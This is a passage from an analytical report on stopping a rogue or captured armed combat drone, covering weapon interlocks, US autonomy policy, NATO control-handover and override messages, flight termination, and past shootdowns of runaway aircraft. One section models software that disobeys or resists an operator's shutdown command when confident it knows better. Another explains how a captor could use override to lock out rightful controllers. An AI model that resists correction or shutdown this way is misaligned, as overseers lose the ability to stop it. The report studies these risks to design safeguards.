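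No lost-link rule catches a competent hijacker, because a captured aircraft still has a working link.

### Which attacks each safeguard would stop

The safeguards cover different causes. The entries below are inferences, and they assume that the equipment itself is working.

| Safeguard | Attacks it could stop | Attacks it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time assurance for height and boundaries | Those that require the aircraft to leave its permitted area, whether a fault or a badly specified goal causes them | Attacks from inside the area; deception about the aircraft's position |
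| Separate arming and release consent | Accidental firing; a software fault or badly specified goal that leads to a shot without consent | Mistaken identity or deception that also convinces the operator; capture by someone with the codes |
| IFF query before release | Mistaken identity; a fault that puts a friend on the target list; deception about the target | Attacks on friends that do not reply; capture, if the enemy can disable the check |
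| No-fire area | Attacks on friends inside it, including those caused by mistaken identity | Attacks on friends elsewhere; deception about position |
| Weapons locked after lost link | Any attack that begins while the link is down | Any attack while a link is working, including a captor's |

Mistaken identity is probably the least expensive cause to remedy, using an IFF query that the mission software cannot bypass. Capture is the hardest cause to stop from inside the aircraft, because whoever is giving the orders may also be able to unlock the weapons. Separate codes for flying, arming and firing would at least force an enemy to steal more than one.

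### What US rules require

The 2021 guide describes good practice and is not binding. A programme that departs from a precept should record its engineering reasons, and an official with authority to accept the risk should approve the departure. Most design precepts in the 2018 draft used "shall", while the published ones use "should". The draft also called for partitioning non-deterministic software as well as safety-critical software. The final precept mentions only safety-significant software and adds "appropriately", which leaves designers more room to decide how much separation is enough.

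The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets binding policy and replaced the 2012 edition. It aims in part to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures in these weapons. The 2012 edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It defined an "unintended engagement" to include damage to people or objects that "human operators did not intend to be the targets". A missile fired at a tanker by mistake would fit that definition, even if an operator had approved the shot believing the tanker was a bomber.

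The directive requires designers to make a weapon complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator again. The 2012 edition also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting and engaging new targets by itself if communications failed. These requirements support consents that expire, geographical limits and a lock on the weapons after the link is lost.

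The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that this does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves every shot. The Air Force has a stricter rule for CCA, but it could change that rule. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If that were true of a CCA, nothing physical would enforce the Air Force's rule. An interlock built into the weapon circuit would be harder to remove quietly than a rule.

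In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. No new edition appears to have become public by early December. One may exist, since the law requires the department to notify only the defence committees in Congress, within 30 days of any change, and not the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 edition is the best public guide to what designers must do.

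US targeting doctrine has already moved towards more autonomy. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved in April 2026 describes future AI systems that would initiate actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, which first reported the revision, that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not choose or strike targets by itself. These statements can both be true, because the official was describing current practice. For a CCA, however, the change would mean that the aircraft could attack unless a person stopped it in time, instead of having to wait for a person's approval.

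Safeguards also need checking after the aircraft enters service, because a CCA's monitor may pass every test before delivery and then encounter a new missile, radar or software update that its testers never saw. GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten of more than 300 projects is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey also concerned a separate memo on responsible AI, so it does not measure compliance with the safety guide. Still, an office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

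## Taking control from outside

Onboard safeguards will miss some attacks, including any that the operator approved by mistake. Anyone who notices the mistake in time can still send the aircraft a command. But a radio link that lets a friendly destroyer stop the CCA might also let an enemy steer it, so engineers have to decide whose commands the aircraft will accept.

### Three commands and what they need

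The mildest command hands control to another station, such as the F-22, whose pilot can then give the CCA new orders. An abort is stronger. It cancels the mission and puts the aircraft into its preset safe state, such as circling over empty sea with its weapons locked. Both commands are overrides. The most severe command is flight termination.

Each command depends on a chain of equipment and can fail if any part of that chain does. The entries below are inferences from the general design of such aircraft.

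| Command | Receiver | Keys | Command path | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over control | The ordinary data link, within range of the new station | A key that the new station shares with the aircraft | Software that approves the change and then carries out the new orders | Engine and control surfaces |
| Abort the mission | The ordinary data link or a backup | The present controller's key | An abort function that reaches the flight controls and weapon circuit, preferably without passing through the mission software | Engine, control surfaces and weapon lock |
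| End the flight | A termination receiver, preferably separate from the data link | The termination code | A direct connection from the receiver to the termination equipment | Only the device that ends the flight, such as a fuel valve |

A handover helps when the problem is with the old controller or its link to the aircraft. The operator's console may have crashed, or an enemy may be jamming the distant ground station while the F-22 is close enough for its signal to get through. But a handover doesn't fix a fault in the aircraft. If the mission software doesn't respond to orders to turn away, it probably won't respond to the F-22 pilot's orders either. An abort command can still work if its path bypasses the mission software. The US Department of Defense safety guide recommends an abort function, but the precept that recommends it doesn't specify the command's path.

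A working receiver can also lose the signal during an attack. Behzadan (2017), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks*, notes that an antenna under the fuselage may lose contact with the ground when the aircraft half-rolls or climbs steeply. Some aircraft can steer their antennas to block signals from a jammer's direction, but an enemy may cause them to block friendly signals too. Stations in several directions would therefore be more likely to reach the aircraft than stations side by side.

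### How NATO's standard passes control

STANAG 4586 is a NATO standard meant to let one country's control station work with another's uncrewed aircraft. Nothing public shows whether CCA follow it, but it describes in detail how control can change hands. A draft of its third edition, which later editions may have changed, defines five levels of interoperability:

1. Receiving the aircraft's sensor data indirectly.
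2. Receiving the sensor data directly from the aircraft.
3. Controlling and monitoring the payload, which can include weapons.
4. Controlling and monitoring the aircraft, except during launch and recovery.
5. Controlling and monitoring launch and recovery.

Each level is a separate permission, so one station could fly a CCA at level 4 while another controlled its missiles at level 3. The control station can be on land, on a ship or in another aircraft, as long as its radio terminal is compatible with the uncrewed aircraft's.

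A station asks for control by sending an authorisation request. The request identifies the aircraft, the level, and whether the station wants to control or only monitor. One field has a setting called "override", which here means taking control from a station that has not released it. The standard therefore does provide for a forced takeover. If the ground operator had stopped responding and the destroyer had a compatible station, it would work like this:

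1. The destroyer requests level 4 control and receives a refusal, because the ground station still holds the aircraft.
2. The destroyer repeats the request with the field set to override and displaces the ground station.
3. It requests control of the missiles. A station that controls the aircraft can take a payload from whichever station holds it.
4. It sends a steering command, and the aircraft should begin the manoeuvre immediately.

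The draft allows a control station up to two seconds to send a request and one second for a steering command. If the radios worked, the whole exchange might take several seconds, but the crew would probably spend far longer deciding to start it.

Another station can forcibly take over the aircraft only if the current controller is not also asserting override. This rule presumably stops two stations from repeatedly taking the aircraft from each other, but it favours whoever asserts override first. An enemy who had captured the CCA could assert override to lock out its rightful controller. If the rightful controller kept override on as a precaution, the destroyer could not take over in an emergency. The draft's description of the aircraft's reply omits the condition on override, so two manufacturers might build systems that behave differently.

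The software that approves requests can run on the aircraft or on the ground. The standard calls it a vehicle-specific module because it also translates standard messages for a particular type of aircraft. If it runs only in the ground station, a failure there may also leave no way to approve the destroyer's takeover, so for this emergency it should run on the aircraft.

Taking control is also harder if the aircraft has a single directional antenna, because the antenna may be pointing at the old station. The standard has messages for coordinating the change, but a station can't send them without an authorised connection, which the destroyer would not yet have.

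A wrong setting could undo a successful takeover. An operator can make a manual heading apply indefinitely or only until the aircraft reaches its next waypoint. With the temporary setting, a CCA that the destroyer had turned away from the tanker could later resume its stored route.

Level 4 control also includes a command to erase encryption keys, which could shut out an enemy but also the aircraft's own side. The draft has a field for erasing all keys in the vehicle but describes the operation as applying to the vehicle's data links, so it is unclear whether the command would also erase the IFF key that makes a rogue CCA appear friendly.

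A station with level 4 control can also terminate the flight. It has to send the command twice, first to arm the system and then to execute the termination. A station without an authorised connection cannot send the command, so the destroyer would have to gain control of the CCA before it could end the flight this way.

### Whose commands should count

Under the US Department of Defense guide, an operator should be able to take control or abort the mission, but the aircraft should accept valid commands only from its controller. These rules conflict if the destroyer's crew sees the CCA attacking but is not its controller. The CCA would break the second rule if it accepted the crew's commands, but it may destroy the tanker if it ignores them.

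The guide's definitions resolve part of the conflict. A "command entity" is a person with the authority to decide who or what controls the system. A "control entity" is the person or software with permission to control it. The command entity can withdraw or transfer that permission, so a commander could make the destroyer's crew the controller, which would make the crew's orders valid. Someone would still need a way to tell the aircraft about the change. Another precept calls for one operator to keep "positive and active control" throughout a transfer, which is impossible if the emergency began because nobody had control.

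The short precepts do not rank two authorised people who disagree. For example, the ground operator may order the CCA to continue while the F-22 pilot orders it to turn away. One workable rule is that the aircraft follows the more cautious command until a commander decides, so holding fire takes priority over firing. But under this rule, an enemy with one stolen code could stop a working aircraft from firing in the middle of a battle.

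Every additional station that can override the aircraft gives an enemy another place to steal a code. Suppose, for illustration, that each station has a 70 percent chance of reaching the aircraft in an emergency and a 1 percent chance that an enemy has its code. Assume these chances are independent.

| Who can override the aircraft | Chance that a friendly override gets through | Chance that an enemy has enough codes |
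|---|---:|---:|
| One station | 70% | 1% |
| Any one of three stations | 97% | 3% |
| Any one of ten stations | More than 99.9% | 10% |
| Any two of three stations acting together | 78% | 0.03% |

Going from one station to three greatly improves the chance of a successful override, but going from three to ten adds less than three percentage points and more than triples the enemy's chance of taking control. Requiring two of three stations to agree does better than a single station on both measures, though reaching agreement takes time the tanker may not have. The figures depend heavily on the stations being independent, but one jammer might block all three, and one stolen code list might expose them all.

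Engineers can reduce the danger by giving different stations different powers. A dozen ships and fighters might hold a code that only locks the CCA's weapons, while two stations hold the codes for steering and firing. A thief with the weapon-lock code could spoil a mission but not turn the CCA against the tanker. This seems better than giving every nearby platform full control, because a platform rarely needs to steer the CCA or fire its weapons to stop an attack.

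### Ending the flight

Test ranges have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem. An experimental aircraft that goes off course might crash into a town, so a range safety officer needs a way to bring it down even if its normal controls have failed. A typical flight termination system works in three steps:

1. The officer watches the aircraft's track and sends a coded radio command if the aircraft crosses a limit set before the flight.
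2. A receiver separate from the aircraft's ordinary data link checks the code. It has its own battery, so it can work after a general electrical failure.
3. The receiver directly operates equipment that ends the flight, for example by cutting off the fuel, forcing the aircraft into a dive or setting off an explosive charge.

US ranges commonly require a reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence, meaning the evidence should give 95 percent confidence that the system would fail no more than once in a thousand uses. Proving this by testing alone would take 2,995 trials without a failure, because a system that failed once in a thousand uses would have just under a 5 percent chance of passing that many. Engineers therefore rely heavily on duplicate parts, component tests and design analysis.

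In STANAG 4586, the termination command travels from the control station through the vehicle-specific module. A failure in the ordinary control system could therefore block the command unless the aircraft's builder adds a separate path. For stopping a rogue CCA, the most valuable feature of the range safety system is that it is separate from the ordinary control system.

A separate receiver can also destroy a healthy aircraft. In March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, crashed in California after its receiver, working as designed, picked up a termination signal that was not meant for it. According to the usual account, people at a range in neighbouring Nevada were testing a transmitter on the Global Hawk's frequency, and the two ranges had not coordinated properly. A unique code for each flight would make such accidents less likely. In combat, it would also keep a command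 for one rogue CCA from bringing down the others on the same patrol.

Cutting off the fuel may not protect the tanker. For example, if an aircraft at 30,000 feet glides ten feet forward for every foot it descends, it could travel almost 50 nautical miles after its engine stops. A termination system for an armed aircraft should therefore lock the weapons at once and then force a steep descent.

Public sources do not appear to settle whether operational CCA will carry this equipment. There are several plausible reasons to leave it out. It adds weight and maintenance, and explosive charges would add a hazard for ground crews. A combat patrol may also lack the powerful transmitters and cleared ground beneath the aircraft that a range has. An enemy who learned the codes could use them to destroy the aircraft.

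Automatic self-destruction creates a further risk, because an attacker may be able to trigger it without a code. Behzadan describes how false sensor readings could make an uncrewed aircraft destroy itself as though an enemy had captured it. A termination system that requires a coded command from a person avoids this attack, but it works only if someone can send the command.

A separate receiver that only locks the weapons would be a useful compromise. It would keep much of the range system's independence, and a stolen code or an accidental signal would end one mission instead of destroying an aircraft. It could not stop a CCA from ramming the tanker. Preventing that would still require a working override, termination or a weapon fired from another platform.

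### Could the software have a reason to resist?

So far, commands have failed because of broken equipment or enemy action. A command could also fail because the aircraft's software calculates that ignoring it would produce a better result. This is the serious concern behind Hamilton's invented story about a drone that attacked its operator.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the question with a simple model. A machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It aims to produce the best result for that person but is uncertain what the person would value.

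Suppose a CCA is considering a shot. There is a 90 percent chance that the target is an enemy, in which case the shot is worth +10. There is a 10 percent chance that it is the tanker, in which case the shot is worth −50. These values are illustrative. The three choices have the following expected values:

- **Fire immediately:** 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.
- **Switch off:** 0.
- **Let a well-informed person decide:** 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

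The person allows the good shot and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 5 more than firing. More generally, if an action has value *U* and stopping it has value 0, a perfectly informed and rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring therefore never does worse on average than acting immediately or switching off, and it does better if the machine thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

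However, if the operator makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the target is an enemy or the tanker, deferring has an expected value of 9 − 14*e*. At an error rate of 20 percent, this is 6.2, still better than firing immediately. Above about 36 percent, firing immediately has the higher expected value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are high. In their model, the probability that a person allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more erratic decisions. With *β* = 10, the operator would allow the good shot about 73 percent of the time and the shot at the tanker less than 1 percent of the time, and deferring would be worth about 6.5. With *β* = 50, the operator would allow the shot at the tanker about 27 percent of the time, and deferring would be worth about 3.6, which is less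 than firing.

The machine's confidence has an even larger effect. In the next table, the values for a good and a bad shot are the same as before, and the operator is again equally likely to err in either case.

| Software's confidence that the target is an enemy | Value of firing immediately | Value of deferring to a perfect operator | Operator error rate above which firing scores better |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
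| 90% | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Software that is completely certain gains nothing by consulting even a perfect operator, and does worse by consulting anyone who might be wrong. This is especially dangerous if the software has confidently mistaken the tanker for a bomber, because it would treat the operator's refusal as a human error when that refusal was the only thing protecting the tanker. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, in its model, a machine overseen by a person who is not fully rational leaves its off-switch working only if the machine is uncertain, and even then it may not defer.

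*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an overly uncertain machine will defer too often to be of much use. A CCA that asked its operator to confirm every turn would also add to the workload that already worries the Air Force. The software's confidence needs to match how often it is right, particularly in unfamiliar conditions.

The calculation also changes if the link to the operator can fail. Suppose the CCA holds fire whenever it receives no reply. If the link fails with probability *q*, deferring to a perfect operator is worth 9 × (1 − *q*), compared with 4 points for firing immediately. Once *q* exceeds about 56 percent, software that could fire without asking would score better by doing so. If silence instead counted as permission, deferring would be worth 9 − 5*q*, which never falls below 4. Holding fire when there is no reply best protects the tanker,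 but it can give the software an incentive to bypass the operator.

Interference that produced random answers would be worse than silence treated as permission. If the CCA received permission half the time regardless of the target, deferring would be worth only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for a random answer is never worth more than choosing the better of acting and switching off. In their model, an off-switch is useful because the person's decision gives information about whether the action is good.

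The operator may also have less information than the machine. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a machine sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, because it has information that the person lacks. A CCA close to its target could be in that position. Giving the operator more information may not solve this, because in the same analysis adding limited communication can sometimes make the machine defer less.

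In these models, a machine is sometimes right to resist being shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. A CCA should likewise ignore a shutdown command from an enemy. But software confident enough to reject a bad command may also reject a good one from the destroyer.

It is uncertain how far this applies to current CCA. The game assumes software that can compare obeying a person with bypassing them and choose between the two. A conventional program that carries out a valid steering command makes no such comparison. Software trained to maximise a score might, but only if it could bypass the operator.

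Engineers can put the weapon lock and the abort path outside the software's control so that they don't have to rely on its calculation. Run-time assurance already enforces some flight limits this way.

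## Shooting the aircraft down

If the CCA does not respond to any command and its weapon locks have failed, only another platform's weapon can stop it. Armed forces have shot down their own uncrewed aircraft several times since the 1950s, and in several cases hitting the aircraft was harder than deciding to fire. The table lists the best-known cases, including one in which the pilots held fire.

| Aircraft | Who decided | What they tried first | Time available | Weapon | Where it came down |
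|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US F6F target drone, 1956 | The Navy asked for help and the Air Force sent two jets | Radio commands | Until the fuel ran out, after repeated turns towards Los Angeles | 208 rockets, no hits | A field near Palmdale, California |
| Soviet MiG-23 fighter, 1989 | Ground controllers allowed a shot; two US pilots held fire | Escorting it | A flight of about 900 km | None | A farmhouse in Belgium |
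| US E-2C radar aircraft, 1991 | Navy commanders | Nothing reported | Not reported | 20 mm cannon | Probably the sea off Syria |
| US MQ-9 drone, 2009 | The US Air Force; no commander named | Repeated attempts to regain control | Long enough to send a fighter from Bagram | One missile, then a deliberate crash | A mountainside in northern Afghanistan |
| Ukrainian TB2 drone, 2023 | The Ukrainian Air Force | Nothing reported | At least 15 to 20 minutes | Mobile fire groups | Kyiv |
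| Russian S-70 drone, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One short-range missile | Ukrainian-held land near Kostyantynivka |

### Runaway aircraft, 1956 to 1991

The US Navy had converted some F6F Hellcats, propeller fighters from the Second World War, into radio-controlled targets. On 16 August 1956, one took off from Point Mugu, on the California coast, for a missile test, but it stopped responding to commands and turned towards Los Angeles. The Navy called the Air Force, which sent two F-89 Scorpion interceptors, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday*.

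The crews waited for the drone to reach thinly populated land, but a design fault in their automatic firing system kept the rockets from launching while the jets were turning. They switched to manual firing, but had no gunsights because the Air Force had removed them, expecting the automatic system to make them unnecessary. Each jet fired 104 unguided rockets in three salvos, and all of them missed. The rockets started brush fires that burned about 600 acres, and fragments hit a car and two homes in Palmdale, though nobody was hurt. The drone ran out of fuel and crashed in an open field. Leaving it alone would have done far less damage, but nobody could have known that while it was circling near Los Angeles.

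Holding fire turned out worse in July 1989, when a Soviet colonel ejected from his MiG-23 and it kept flying west, probably on autopilot. Two US F-15 pilots intercepted it and saw that the cockpit was empty. Controllers approved a shot over the North Sea, according to We Are The Mighty, a military history and news site. The pilots held back because they did not know how long the MiG had been flying, and in bad weather its debris might have hit nearby towns. They expected it to run out of fuel and fall into the English Channel.

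The MiG turned south before it reached the sea and hit a farmhouse near Kortrijk, killing an 18-year-old man. A late prediction had put the crash in an empty field and rated it "non risky", according to Remembering My Soldiers' *Bellegem MIG Monument*. The Belgian government protested to Moscow that nobody had warned it. The colonel apologised the next day and said he would have stayed in the aircraft if he had foreseen what would happen (quoted in The National Interest's *That Time Two U.S. F-15s Intercepted a Pilotless Russian MiG-23* (2019)). The MiG did not belong to the side that intercepted it, so the case is weak evidence of attitudes to destroying one's own aircraft. It does show that a plan to fire only over a safe area can fail, because the aircraft may never reach one.

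The US Navy had an easier shot on 8 July 1991. An E-2C Hawkeye, an unarmed radar aircraft, had just left the carrier Forrestal when its crew saw an engine-fire warning. All five bailed out, leaving it on autopilot at about 180 knots, but it kept flying towards Syria. According to *The Day a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet Shot Down One of Their* (Fratus, 2021), commanders feared it would endanger ships or crash in a populated part of Syria or Cyprus, so they sent an F/A-18 pilot, who broke it apart with his cannon. Fratus places the shootdown over open water but also says the Hawkeye had entered Syrian airspace, which could both be true if it was just off the coast.

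### Armed drones that left their controllers

The MQ-9 Reaper case in Afghanistan is a closer match to a rogue CCA, because the Reaper was armed and its controllers had lost control of it during a combat mission. According to the U.S. Air Force's brief official account, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace on 13 September 2009, so a crewed US aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down. The Reaper hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of injured civilians.

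The remaining details come from leaked Pentagon documents that the New York Times reported the following year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, controllers tried repeatedly to regain control of the Reaper before an F-15E took off from Bagram Airfield to stop it reaching Tajikistan. The fighter's AIM-9 missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. The Reaper's controller, who had regained control at the last minute, then steered it into the mountain.

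The crash was safer because the link came back and a person could choose where the damaged aircraft would fall. A controller trying to stop a rogue CCA should therefore keep sending commands even after somebody has fired at it. A command to lock the weapons might get through in the last few seconds, and a command to turn might take the wreck away from people.

Ukraine shot down one of its own drones over its capital, Kyiv, on 4 May 2023. The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish-made propeller drone that can carry missiles, had gone out of control during a scheduled flight at about eight in the evening. The Ukrainian Air Force said it sent mobile fire groups, small teams that move air defence guns by vehicle, because an uncontrolled drone over Kyiv could have "undesirable consequences" (Ukrainska Pravda's *Bayraktar drone out of control was shot down over Kyiv* (2023)). Its spokesman later said nobody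 yet knew why the drone had become unmanageable, according to Espreso's *Air Force comments on shooting down Ukrainian Bayraktar over Kyiv*.

The shooting lasted 15 to 20 minutes, even though the target was large and slow. An account that tracks weapons in Ukraine, quoted in The Aviationist (2023), contradicts the official version by claiming that a surface-to-air missile brought the drone down. People outside the air force were also confused about whose drone it was, and the president's chief of staff first announced that the defenders had shot down an enemy drone, according to Saudi Gazette's *Ukraine shoots down own drone over central Kyiv* (2023). If word about a rogue CCA spread as unevenly, one friendly crew might try to destroy it while another tried to protect it.

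The S-70 Okhotnik is the closest in type to a CCA. It is a jet-powered combat drone as large as a fighter, and Russia designed it to work with the crewed Su-57. On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine. Neither government had officially explained the shootdown when the BBC published *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, so the reasons given for it are inferences.

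Video shows one jet firing at another at close range, and the wreckage was clearly from an S-70. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024) treats both points as established but could not confirm that the shooter was an Su-57. Most analysts think the operators had lost control, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and that Russia destroyed the drone to prevent its capture. Black, Kennedy and Lucas (2024), in *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine*, state the loss of control as fact. A former US official suggested that Russia might have staged the incident to mislead its enemies, though this seems unlikely (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*).

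If Russia shot down the S-70 to protect a secret, the missile was a poor choice, because Ukrainian forces recovered a largely intact outer wing, most of the engine and parts of a glide bomb. The bomb suggests that the S-70 was armed, but nothing indicates that it had threatened Russian troops. A Russian military blogger with air force connections was also guessing when he listed several possible causes, including a failure of the drone's own "brains" and an enemy takeover, which would resemble the capture of a CCA.

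Keeping equipment secret may require a second attack after the aircraft is down. US forces destroyed an MQ-9 after it made a forced landing, according to *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026). Its crew had flown it remotely for nearly ten minutes without power, which supports the case for locking an aircraft's weapons before cutting off its fuel.

### Stray drones over the Baltic states

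In 2026, NATO pilots repeatedly had to decide whether to fire at drones that probably belonged to a friendly country. Ukraine was attacking targets in north-western Russia, and some of its drones ended up in the Baltic states. By the end of November, the drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times, and six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The Estonian defence minister said possible causes included mistakes in setting routes and interference from Russian air defences.

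One of these drones hit the chimney of an Estonian power plant in March without injuring anyone. This is the closest any of the cases comes to an aircraft attacking a friendly country, but there is no evidence that the drone had selected the chimney as a target.

On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another drone over Estonia. Latvia had warned Estonia beforehand, and the F-16s were already in the air on a training flight. A single missile hit the drone at 12:14, according to ERR's *Intruding drone shot down by Romanian fighter jet in Estonia*. In Estonian World's *NATO jet shoots down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, the head of Estonia's air force said the pilot had first identified the drone by eye, as the rules require in peacetime, and that good weather made this easier. Ukraine apologised.

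A resident said the wreck fell about 30 metres from the nearest home, but then defence minister Hanno Pevkur said it was hundreds of metres away. In ERR's *Defense minister*, he said officials had weighed the danger to populated areas against the available responses and expected little or no damage on the ground. He also said nobody can predict exactly where a drone will land, even when it is hit only 300 metres up.

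NATO jets also shot down drones over Latvia in June (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*) and August (Gulf News, *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*). When Gulf News reported the August incident, the authorities were still investigating where the drone had come from.

The pilots who chased a drone across Lithuania on 11 November were less successful. Radar operators detected it at about 1:20 am. The pilots found it near Kaunas but held fire because it was over a city. They later tried twice to shoot it down and failed, and searchers found the remains of one missile in the north of the country (Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026)). The drone flew on into Latvia. It was one of at least four that strayed into the Baltic states that night, according to Sytas and Golubkova's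 *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

### An accepted last resort

Air forces from three countries have destroyed their own aircraft when they could no longer control them. The War Zone calls keeping a fighter ready to shoot down a stray drone "a normal contingency" and says the United States had to shoot down its own drones several times during its wars after 2001. Air forces usually did this to protect people below, stop the aircraft from crossing a border, or keep its technology from an enemy.

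In accounts of earlier attempts, people generally began with something less drastic than shooting. They sent radio commands to the Hellcat and the Reaper. In an older incident, other jets circled a crewless US Navy Cutlass carrying a bomb and rocket pods and tried to steer it with their exhaust, according to a witness in Air & Space Magazine (2017). This shows how far pilots will go to avoid shooting, but the method is hard to recommend near a CCA that might fire at the helper.

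None of these aircraft is known to have been attacking its own side. Most kept to a course or circled, and their controllers usually knew they had lost control and could tell the shooters. With a rogue CCA, a controller who mistakenly approved its attack may still believe that it is working properly. The shooters would then have to shoot it down against the controller's advice. None of the published accounts describes anyone having to do that.

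The published cases may also mislead readers about how often shootdowns work, because a drone that crashes in a desert is less likely to make the news than one that falls on a capital or into enemy hands. The cases show that armed forces accept shootdowns, but they are not enough to calculate a success rate.

### How long a shot takes

Suppose a CCA turns towards friendly troops 30 km away and flies at 250 metres a second. It will be overhead in 120 seconds. A missile averaging 800 metres a second needs 25 seconds to cover 20 km, so somebody has to fire within 95 seconds. These figures are illustrative, as is this way of dividing up the time:

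1. **0 to 30 seconds:** somebody notices the turn and realises that nobody ordered it.
2. **30 to 65 seconds:** the controller confirms that the CCA is not following its task and orders a test turn, which it ignores.
3. **65 to 85 seconds:** a person with engagement authority hears the evidence and gives permission.
4. **85 to 95 seconds:** the crew selects the right track and launches a missile.
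5. **120 seconds:** the missile reaches the CCA as it arrives over the troops.

This sequence leaves no margin for error. If the commander takes 40 seconds to answer instead of 20, the missile arrives too late. The schedule also assumes that the commander is already listening, which is optimistic during a battle.

A CCA with missiles can attack the troops from a distance, so the deadline for shooting it down is the moment it can release a weapon. The next table changes only the distance from which it attacks.

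| Distance from the troops at weapon release | Time until release | Time left to notice, confirm, authorise and launch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 km | 120 s | 95 s |
| 10 km | 80 s | 55 s |
| 20 km | 40 s | 15 s |
| 25 km | 20 s | None; the shot would arrive 5 s late |

If the weapon has a range of 20 km, the defenders have 15 seconds for the whole process, which is probably too little if they start from the beginning. They might manage it if they were already watching the CCA because of an earlier fault code or refused command. An earlier warning would therefore help more than any likely improvement in the missile, since it could save a minute or more, while doubling the missile's speed would save only about 12 seconds.

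Once the CCA has released a weapon, destroying the aircraft can usually prevent only the next shot. Some long-range missiles receive course corrections from the aircraft that launched them, so destroying the CCA might also make the first shot miss, but the troops could not rely on this.

A miss uses up time as well. If the crew takes five seconds to see that the first missile has missed, and the second takes 25 more to arrive, the crew has to fire the first within 65 seconds instead of 95. Firing two missiles together avoids this delay. If each has an illustrative 70 percent chance of hitting, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one hits is 91 percent. But jamming that defeated one missile would probably defeat the other. Firing two also doubles the number of missiles flying near friendly aircraft, and a missile that misses can fall on a populated area, as rockets did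 in Palmdale.

The wreckage can be dangerous even after a successful shot. Without air resistance, debris from an aircraft at 10,000 metres would fall for about 45 seconds and could travel 11 km forwards at the CCA's original speed. Air resistance would shorten that distance, especially for light fragments, but a CCA hit just short of the troops might still fall on them. It is best to hit it well before it reaches them, which is another reason to decide early.

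None of the uncrewed aircraft in the published cases had to be stopped this quickly. In the Lithuanian chase, the pilots had time to wait until the drone had left a city and then fire twice. Crews who believe they are under attack can decide within a few minutes whether to fire, but they have mistakenly shot down several friendly aircraft after making that kind of decision.

### Fighters, missile crews and other drones

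A crewed fighter near the CCA is probably the best shooter. Its pilot can check the aircraft by eye, as the F-15 pilots did in 1989, and may be close enough to fire with very little delay. At the speeds used above, a missile launched from 3 km behind the CCA reaches it in about five and a half seconds. A missile launched from 20 km away takes about 36 seconds from behind, because the CCA is flying away from it, and about 19 seconds from directly ahead.

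This advantage depends on a fighter already being in the right place. Pevkur said that using the Portuguese jets on alert in Estonia, instead of the Romanian ones already flying, would have taken a few minutes longer. That delay would have been acceptable for a stray drone crossing the countryside, but a CCA could complete its attack in that time. Chasing an aircraft can also expose the pilot to the enemy. The fighter that chased the S-70 followed it deep into airspace that Ukraine defended heavily, and a commander might not risk a crewed fighter that way.

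The two misses over Lithuania cannot be used to estimate how often a fighter would hit a CCA. The drone's type was unknown, and small, slow drones are hard for fast jets to hit, particularly at night. A CCA is larger and its jet engine gives off more heat, but it flies much faster and might manoeuvre to avoid the missile.

A ship or ground battery can watch a large area for hours without running low on fuel. If it lies between the CCA and the people under threat, its missile also meets the aircraft nearly head-on. The destroyer below the tanker could be in that position and would have more missiles than a fighter carries. However, its crew would rely mainly on radar, and if the CCA was close to the tanker, they might struggle to tell which of the two the missile was following.

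Keeping these defences ready is expensive. Estonia has weapons that can destroy drones, but its defence minister said manning them around the clock in peacetime would take more than 1,000 people. Its radars also detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so a low-flying aircraft might be close before anyone could shoot.

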